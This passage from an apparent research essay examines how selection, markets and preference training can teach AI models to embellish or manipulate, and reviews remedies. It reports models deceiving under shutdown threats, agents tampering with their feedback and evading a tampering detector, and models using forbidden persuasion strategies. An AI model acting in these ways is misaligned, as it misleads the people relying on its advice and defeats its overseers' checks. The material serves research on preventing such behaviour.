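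However, besides announcing a competition, the prompt told the models that the loser would receive no benefits and be removed from the platform. The models could also read each other's earlier contributions, so one model's boasting may have encouraged the others.

*Lying to Win* (2026) separates the effect of competition from the effect of threats by having three models play a game under the same rules and changing only the stated incentive. No model deceived when the prompt neither defined losing nor made a threat. When the prompt defined what counted as losing, Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived in 1.28% of games and Qwen-3-235B in 0.32%. When the prompt threatened the model with shutdown, the rates were 26.72% and 42.00%, respectively. GPT-4o did not deceive under any of the prompts.

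The threat may therefore explain much of what Ma and colleagues saw. But exaggerating in an essay is less extreme than outright deception in a game, so milder competition might be enough to cause it. *neuralFOMO* (2025) found that when researchers added quiet competition or uneven credit, several models changed their choices in ways that suggested a drive to stay ahead of other models. Most models denied this tendency when asked directly, so a city would learn little by asking its model whether competition affects its plans.

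The results also depend on the judge. Ma and colleagues added a judge that commented on each round using criteria such as correctness and clarity. It reduced the over-competition score on the persuasive essays from 1.18 to 0.71 and improved factuality on both open-ended tasks. But accuracy at finding facts fell from 0.20 to 0.10, possibly because the judge discouraged speculative answers that the search needed. A judge that favoured particular models regardless of what they wrote led to much more flattery.

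None of these models were trained on the judges' choices in the experiments. They had presumably gone through preference training, though, so they may have learned to compete for approval then. Testing models trained only to predict text would help settle this.

Announcing a competition affects the model only while the announcement is in the prompt. Deleting it should stop the effect, unless the rest of the brief also implies a competition, as a request for ten plans for the council to choose from does. The model's general knowledge of how people win competitions comes from its training and stays in its weights, so the behaviour can return with the next hint of competition.

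### Choosing between whole models

Suppliers make several versions of a model and decide which to release. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats these decisions as a round of selection on top of training. For example, users' reactions influenced the decision when Meta tested its chat characters and when OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that choosing between models can bring out behaviour that the models' training does not reward. In one experiment, each learner repeatedly played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating rather than defecting lowered the current turn's reward by half a point but raised the next turn's by one point. Always cooperating averaged 0 points a turn, and always defecting averaged −0.5. But the training counted only the current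 turn's reward, so it favoured defecting.

The researchers then added an outer loop that, at regular intervals, replaced the lowest-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the highest-scoring 20% and randomly adjusted settings such as how fast they learned. Large populations often came to cooperate under this loop, whereas learners almost always defected without it. Learners that happened to be cooperating tended to have higher scores when the loop compared them, because they were collecting the benefit of their previous move, so copying spread their weights through the population. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons both strengthened the effect.

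Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the researchers had used short-sighted training precisely to stop learners from investing in later rewards. In flood planning, the equivalent would be a supplier that trains its models only to predict water levels but keeps the versions whose contracts cities renew. A version that gradually made officials easier to please would have an advantage, even though its training never rewarded this.

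Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which reading about a topic increased users' interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked the top story. They trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with and without the outer loop. With the loop, the predictions became more accurate, but users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, the loop led to more change than ordinary training did at the same level, so accuracy alone does not explain the difference. The researchers built the simulation so that stories would change users, so it doesn't measure how easily real readers change.

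One attempt to remove the incentive moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the next learner got the benefit of its investment. This almost eliminated the problem in most versions of the simple game, but worked poorly in the news simulation. The incentive can also arise without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a single learner using a standard algorithm called Q-learning kept cooperating because its current move was correlated with its previous move.

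Best-of-N selection can also be applied to whole models instead of answers. This has happened on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many private versions against users' votes and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, before it released Llama 4.

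Picking the highest-scoring version partly selects for luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the optimizer's curse applies again, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. The company would overrate its model, but users would get the same model whichever copy it picked.

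When the versions differ, the choice can also change what users get. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, although even these scores have overlapping margins of error, and they don't show whether the winner was better or just more appealing. Simulations in the paper also show a benefit from testing more versions, but its reported size is inconsistent, at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

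A small advantage in people's choices can decide which version a supplier keeps. Suppose version A embellishes 10% of its flood plans, version B embellishes 5%, and they are otherwise identical. Officials compare one plan from each, always prefer an embellished plan to a plain one, and otherwise choose at random. Version A wins 52.5% of the comparisons. After 100 comparisons it will be ahead about two times in three, and after 3,000 it will almost always be ahead. If the supplier keeps the leader, every city gets twice as many embellished plans as it would from version B, although no choice has changed any model's weights. The rate could increase again if the supplier develops next year's versions from version A and chooses between them in the same way.

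The surviving model's weights reflect the officials' taste, so clearing its prompt or memory doesn't remove the effect. The effect lasts as long as the supplier uses that model or builds on it. To reset it, the supplier would have to go back to an earlier version or choose between versions on some other measure.

It can also be hard to separate this kind of selection from training. A company collects more of the prompts people write on Chatbot Arena with each private version it tests there. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test designed to resemble the site rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

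### Competition between suppliers

Customers also choose between models. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that developers can avoid rewarding manipulation by judging advice on what would happen if the client followed it. That judgement doesn't depend on how likely the client is to accept the advice, so pushing the client to accept it earns no extra reward. But Drexler warned that competition between developers could still favour manipulation. If they measure success by demand for their systems' output, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false.

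The incentive can arise even if no supplier trains on choices. Cities renew contracts with suppliers whose plans they enjoy reading, and other suppliers lose business. Drexler supports this warning with analogies rather than an experiment. The warning applies best where customers can't judge quality soon after buying, as with flood plans.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* gives a small demonstration that market selection can reduce quality without any participant aiming to. The agents adapted through their prompts. In one condition, they came to use fewer tokens, and their accuracy fell. Accuracy was linked to token use, so the paper attributes the fall to selection across the whole population rather than to any agent exploiting the rules. The result supports only part of Drexler's argument, because the agents were saving tokens rather than trying to attract buyers.

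Market pressure can outlast any one model. Suppose a supplier deletes its records and restores an older version of its model. If cities still buy the plans they most enjoy reading, the supplier will lose customers to a rival whose plans are more appealing. The pressure would ease only if cities started to buy for other reasons, such as how well a supplier's earlier plans had held up in storms.

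## How can human choice be kept from teaching persuasion?

The most direct remedy is for the supplier never to train on officials' choices. The share of embellished plans then stays at 5%, instead of growing to 98% over ten rounds as it did in the curation loop.

Filtering continues, so an official who likes embellished plans will still tend to pick them. The supplier also has to keep previously chosen plans out of the prompt, and avoid deciding which version of the model to release by how often its plans are chosen.

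Throwing away people's choices also throws away information about what they want. Suppose 5% of plans include a map of the streets that would flood, and the map doubles a plan's odds of being picked because officials find it useful. By the same arithmetic, ten rounds of training would put the map in 98% of plans. A supplier that throws the choices away gives up the map along with the embellishment, and has to find another way to learn that officials want maps, such as asking them. Mixing in original data doesn't help, because it holds back both changes equally.

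### Judging advice by what happens if the client follows it

Drexler proposed a way to keep training on results without rewarding manipulation. Suppose an adviser earns reward according to what happens after it gives advice, and nothing happens if the city rejects the plan. Then

expected value of the advice = P(the city accepts it) × expected value if the city accepts it.

The adviser can increase this product by improving the plan or by making the city more likely to accept it. Drexler expects an adviser trained this way to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks, so that fallible clients adopt the plan it rates best. His remedy is to optimise only the factor that does not depend on how likely the city is to accept the plan.

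For example, say a frank plan would prevent £100 million of flood damage and the city would accept it half the time, while a glossier plan would prevent £80 million and the city would accept it 90% of the time. Training on results favours the glossy plan, which would prevent £72 million of damage on average, compared with £50 million for the frank one. If the model is instead trained on results given acceptance, the frank plan wins by £100 million to £80 million. Two plans that differed only in their prose would score the same under this second method, so it removes the reward for persuasion but does not penalise it. A model that already writes persuasively could go on doing so.

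Drexler adds that the adviser can offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks. Developers can then check that no option is worse than another in every respect, without combining everything the client values into a single score. He acknowledges that this does not rule out options that achieve the stated aim in a harmful way, and that competition may still favour the advice clients find most appealing.

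### What happens to rejected advice

The argument's arithmetic is correct, but nobody observes what a rejected plan would have done. The supplier might train only on accepted plans and reward each one by its results. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, this brings back the product that Drexler wanted to avoid, the chance of acceptance multiplied by the value of the results. The frank plan contributes 100 to the updates half the time and the glossy plan contributes 80 nine times in ten, so they average 50 and 72, the same as if every rejected plan received a reward of zero.

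The usual fix is to divide each result by the probability of the choice that led to it. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes scoring rules that do this, so an adviser's expected score doesn't depend on how likely each action was. In the example, the frank plan would earn 100/0.5, or 200, each time the city accepted it, and the glossy plan would earn 80/0.9, or about 89. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, they would earn 100 and 80, as Drexler intended.

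This works only if every plan has some chance of being chosen and the supplier knows the probabilities. In practice, the city would have to choose by a lottery with known odds. A plan with a 1% chance would earn 10,000 about once in a hundred decisions and nothing otherwise, so the supplier would need a great many decisions to learn what it was worth. Hudson (2024) also points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. For example, a city would not build a useless sea wall because a lottery picked it.

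Without a lottery, the adviser can also gain by influencing who accepts. Suppose half the towns are sheltered and half are exposed, and a plan would prevent £100 million of damage in each sheltered town and £20 million in each exposed one. If every town accepts, the average benefit is £60 million. If the wording puts off the exposed towns, the average among those that accept rises to £100 million, even though each exposed town loses £20 million of protection. The adviser could gain in the same way from timing, if towns adopted its plans just before a run of calm years. Drexler's claim holds when the wording affects only how many clients accept, but it can fail when the wording affects which clients accept or when they do so.

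### Steering between options

Another approach is to reward the adviser for accurately forecasting what each option would do, and let the official pick the option forecast to do best. Hudson uses an example from Othman and Sandholm to show that this can also reward manipulation. In a flood version of the example, wetlands have a 50% chance of keeping the city dry next winter and a wall has a 25% chance. Only the forecast for the chosen option is scored, and the score is the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to the outcome that occurs.

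If the adviser is honest, the official picks the wetlands and the expected score is log 0.5, or −0.69. If it falsely gives the wetlands a 20% chance, the official picks the wall and the expected score is 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75, or −0.56. The adviser gets a better score by steering the city towards the worse option because the wall's failure is easier to predict. Making forecasts conditional on a choice is therefore not enough to make the adviser indifferent to that choice. This does not contradict Drexler, whose adviser earns reward for good results rather than accurate forecasts.

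Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single adviser, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this if the official always picks the option that looks best. The official could choose at random, with the drawbacks above. Or the city could let the adviser choose and pay it in proportion to how good the result is, but the city would then have to put a number on everything it values. Hudson notes that paying this way can also fail if the outcome changes what the city wants or how honestly the city can report it.

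Hudson's solution is to have at least two advisers compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Suppose the honest adviser says 50% for the wetlands and the dishonest one says 20%. The official goes by the more favourable forecast for each option and picks the wetlands. The honest adviser's accuracy score is −0.69 and the dishonest one's is −0.92, so the honest adviser ends up 0.22 ahead. Steering the city towards a more predictable option no longer helps an adviser, because it makes the other adviser's task easier too.

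Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game the official takes the best option and gets honest forecasts for it. The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities and that the official sticks to the more favourable forecast when they disagree. Hudson admits that sticking to it may be hard, but with two advisers, averaging the forecasts also works under a standard assumption about the official's preferences. In a toy environment, competitive training removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster and more completely than taking away the incentive to manipulate. But somebody still has to check the forecasts against what happened, which could take decades for flood defences.

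### Learning only from answers that nobody reads

All these schemes leave the adviser learning from cases in which its words affected somebody. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoid this with a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that learns only from answers nobody reads. After the system answers, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually people read the answer and the system gets no reward. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automatic process later compares it with the truth:

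reward = accuracy score if nobody reads the answer, and 0 otherwise.

A city could use this method to forecast next winter's highest tide. It could hide 1% of the forecasts from officials and score those against a tide gauge. Officials could read the other 99%, and the system would gain nothing by alarming or reassuring them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A prediction that people could read partly fulfilled itself, changing the company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction. A flood forecast made this way would also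 be wrong if officials responded to it by closing a barrier.

The restriction on questions is more serious for a proposer. If nobody reads a flood plan, nobody builds it, and there is no result to score. The same paper offers a partial answer with a second design, an oracle that can only pick from a list of safe answers. To learn which of several research projects is most promising, people fund the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, and reward the oracle for the difference in results. A city could build the oracle's pick on one stretch of shoreline and a randomly chosen scheme on another. An oracle that only picks from a list can't add a sales pitch, but it also can't write a plan, and the city has to pay for the random scheme.

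The random draw comes after the answer so that the system can't predict which cases will become training data and behave well only in those. Paul Christiano gives this reason for a related method in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists remaining problems, including the possibility that training produces a model with some aim other than accuracy on the current question. A commenter adds that several oracles could undermine one another. When one oracle's answer is hidden, people can still read and act on the others' answers, so each could learn from cases in which a prediction had influenced events.

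### Rating a different plan from the one presented

Decoupled approval keeps a human judge but separates the output that affects the world from the output that the judge rates. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that draws two actions independently from the same policy. The model carries out one action and is trained only on the judge's approval of the other.

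Suppose a flattering presentation puts officials in such a good mood that they add three points to any plan they rate that day. They would otherwise give plain plans 5 and flattering plans 4. If they rate the plan they have just heard, the flattering plan wins 7 to 5. With decoupling, the model presents one plan and officials rate another. A good mood then adds three points to whichever plan they rate, so plain plans stay one point ahead on average and training favours them.

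Uesato and colleagues prove this for any distortion that adds the same amount to every possible rating. The policy-gradient update multiplies each rating by the direction that makes the rated action more likely. Because the two actions are drawn independently, the distortion's contribution to the update is, on average, the average distortion times the average direction. The average direction is zero because probabilities always sum to 1, so the distortion drops out.

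They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The agent could also push two blocks, and the distance between them affected its feedback. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Rewarding approval of each individual action, which removes the benefit of preparing to tamper later, reduced this to 26% or 18%, depending on the algorithm. Decoupling reduced it further, to 12% and 6%, and the agents still collected most of the apples. An agent that could not alter its feedback also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. These figures are averages of two runs, each with about 100 million steps of simulated feedback, far more than people could provide.

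Decoupling's main weakness for flood planning is that officials have to read the plan they rate, so flattery in the plan raises its rating. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and acknowledge that the proof's assumption does not hold for them. Officials could also learn from a plan they read that confident prose signals good engineering, which would raise the ratings of confident plans in particular. Decoupling therefore protects against a proposer that changes the officials' mood, but much less against one that writes persuasively. It also requires officials to judge plans without seeing their results, which the researchers expect to be harder.

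### Keeping the pitch away from the judge

Training can avoid rewarding persuasive writing only if its judgments rest on something other than the writing. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) applies this principle to paid advice, where a report should influence the decision but should not supply the standard used to score it. Della Penna's design first converts each report into a standard record of claims, assumptions, forecasts and sources. People can still read the persuasive passages, but these do not count as evidence. The adviser's pay then depends on material outside the report, such as hidden tests or later audits.

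For the flood planner, officials could read the full plans and choose whichever they liked, while engineers who never saw the prose ran each design through a flood simulation. Training would use only the engineers' results. Since the engineers could simulate rejected plans too, the supplier would not need a lottery or have to wait for a storm. But the supplier would need a good simulation, and the model could learn to exploit errors in it. Training would also leave out the officials' views on matters that engineers can't simulate, such as whether residents would accept a wall that blocks their view.

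Della Penna also works out how much leakage between the report and its evaluation such a system can tolerate. Honest advice remains the adviser's best policy if

γ > *D* + 2*L*ε.

Here γ is the amount by which honest advice outscores dishonest advice under a clean evaluation, *D* is the adviser's own interest in what the client decides, and *L* is how much its reward varies with the evaluation. The leakage, ε, is the most the report can change the probability of any evaluation result. Half of the leakage term comes from manipulating the evaluation and half from pandering to an evaluator who is already biased.

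With γ = 0.3, *D* = 0.1 and *L* = 1, the system tolerates leakage of up to 0.1. Doubling the pay doubles γ and *L* but not *D*, which raises the limit to 0.125. However much the client pays, the limit never exceeds 0.15. Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but it can't make up for an evaluator that the adviser can influence. Reward in training plays much the same role as pay, so a supplier that only increases the reward for good plans should run into the same problem.

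### Correcting the reward

A supplier that still wants to train on choices can try to subtract the reward for persuasion. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction for sycophancy. They require that the trained model agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. Among policies that meet this requirement, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the result of ordinary preference training.

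The flood example shows what the answer has to look like. Ordinary training changes the share of embellished plans, and it also changes which plans are common within the embellished group and within the plain group. The requirement concerns only the share. The closest policy therefore keeps everything training taught the model within each group and scales down the whole embellished group until its share is back at 5%. Scaling a group down by a constant factor is equivalent to subtracting a constant from the reward of every plan in it, and that constant is

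λ = max( 0, (1/*t*) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀) ),

where *t* is the strength of training in rounds, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are again the average values of *A*^*t* among plans with and without the feature. If embellishment doubles a plan's appeal, λ is log 2, or 0.69, for any number of rounds. Ten rounds of training would then leave the share at 5% instead of 98%, and the model could still learn to include the map.

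The correction stops the share from growing but does not reduce it below 5%. It also cancels any advantage the feature should have. That does no harm when the feature is agreement with a false belief, but a penalty on confident prose would also count against plans whose confidence was justified. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single penalty. They did not test either version, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N less sycophantic.

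A penalty works only if the supplier can detect the feature it penalises. Suppose a detector misses one embellished plan in five, and these missed plans make up 1% of all plans. With the penalty fixed at 0.69, their odds still double every round, and after ten rounds they make up 91% of the total. Relying on the detector, the supplier would conclude that embellishment had almost disappeared. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar result when they added a penalty from a learned tampering detector to ordinary reinforcement learning. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that did train against it tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped detection in 46%, by moving each block a little at a time.

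### Four remedies for the prosecutors

Wei and colleagues compared several corrections on models they had trained to persuade a simulated juror. One was a prompt, called guidance, that defined 31 permitted persuasion strategies and 11 forbidden ones. Another was to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning on 614 clean demonstrations, trials in which the prosecutor had used no forbidden strategy. These came either from the model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable model. A third correction subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that an auditing model found.

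| Remedy | When measured | Forbidden strategies per game, 4B model | Forbidden strategies per game, 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Guidance and penalties | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
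| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalties | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

The benefits of guidance and demonstrations did not last once the researchers rewarded only the change in the juror's belief. The models soon went back to forbidden strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still did somewhat better than the rest. In some cases a model correctly identified in its reasoning which strategies the prompt prohibited, then used them in its argument anyway. The fourth remedy, training in recognising fabricated claims, barely helped.

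The penalties had a lasting effect because they changed what training rewarded, but they also limited how persuasive the models became. With a basic prompt and no penalties, training increased the shift in the juror's belief by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. With guidance and penalties, the increases were only 27% and 26%. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations raised them to 31% and 48.5%. Less persuasion might be welcome from a flood planner, since the city needs its plans to be good, whether or not they are persuasive.

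The penalties mostly reduced coercion, such as telling the juror what to believe. They had less effect on distortion, which includes fabricated evidence and is closer to embellishing a flood plan. The reductions may also be smaller than they look, because the same auditing model set the penalties and later counted the forbidden strategies. As with the tampering detector, some of the apparent improvement could come from strategies that the auditor does not detect.

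### Testing an update before release

Because each remedy leaves gaps, a developer also needs to check what an update has taught the model. The developer can give the old and new versions the same briefs, without access to memory or a file of past winners, and compare all the plans they write, not only the winners.

The comparison should hold quality fixed, since a new version might write more appealing plans because its engineering has improved. The developer can do this by giving both versions the same finished scheme, with its costs, simulated flood levels and known weaknesses, and asking them only to write it up as a proposal. Auditors who don't know which version wrote which proposal then count the claims that the scheme doesn't support and the weaknesses that the proposal leaves out. If the developer used an automatic auditor in training, it should use a different one for this comparison.

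The developer should also vary what the model knows about the chooser. Some briefs could come from officials known to like reassurance, some from officials known to like frankness, and some from officials whose preference is unknown. A good proposer may adapt its tone or emphasis to the reader, but it should not make unsupported claims to please them. If such claims increase only in proposals for officials who like reassurance, the update has probably taught the model to exploit that preference.

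The developer needs to analyze the results for each kind of official separately, because Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to manipulate the 2% of users who reward it while treating everyone else well. Suppose an update raises the rate of embellishment from 5% to 50% for only one official in fifty. The overall rate rises by less than one percentage point, and the developer would need about 10,000 proposals from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the developer tested only proposals to that kind of official, 20 from each version would usually be enough. Detecting a uniform rise from 5% to 9.5%, the effect of one round in the curation loop, would take about 500 from each version.

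Any further training could change how a model writes. To find out whether the officials' choices caused a change, the developer can train another copy on the same briefs with winners picked at random, and give it the same test. This roughly doubles the cost of the update, so a company that releases a new version every few hours might do it only occasionally.

Auditors can count only the kinds of persuasion they have thought of. To catch others, the developer can show officials pairs of proposals for the same scheme, one from the old version of the system and one from the new, and ask which they would choose. If officials choose the new version's proposals clearly more than half the time, those proposals have become more appealing without any change in the engineering. The reason could be that they explain the scheme better. To check, the developer can ask officials how much flooding they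 expect the scheme to prevent and compare their answers with the simulation. Clearer writing should bring their estimates closer to the simulated figure, while persuasion would tend to push them above it.
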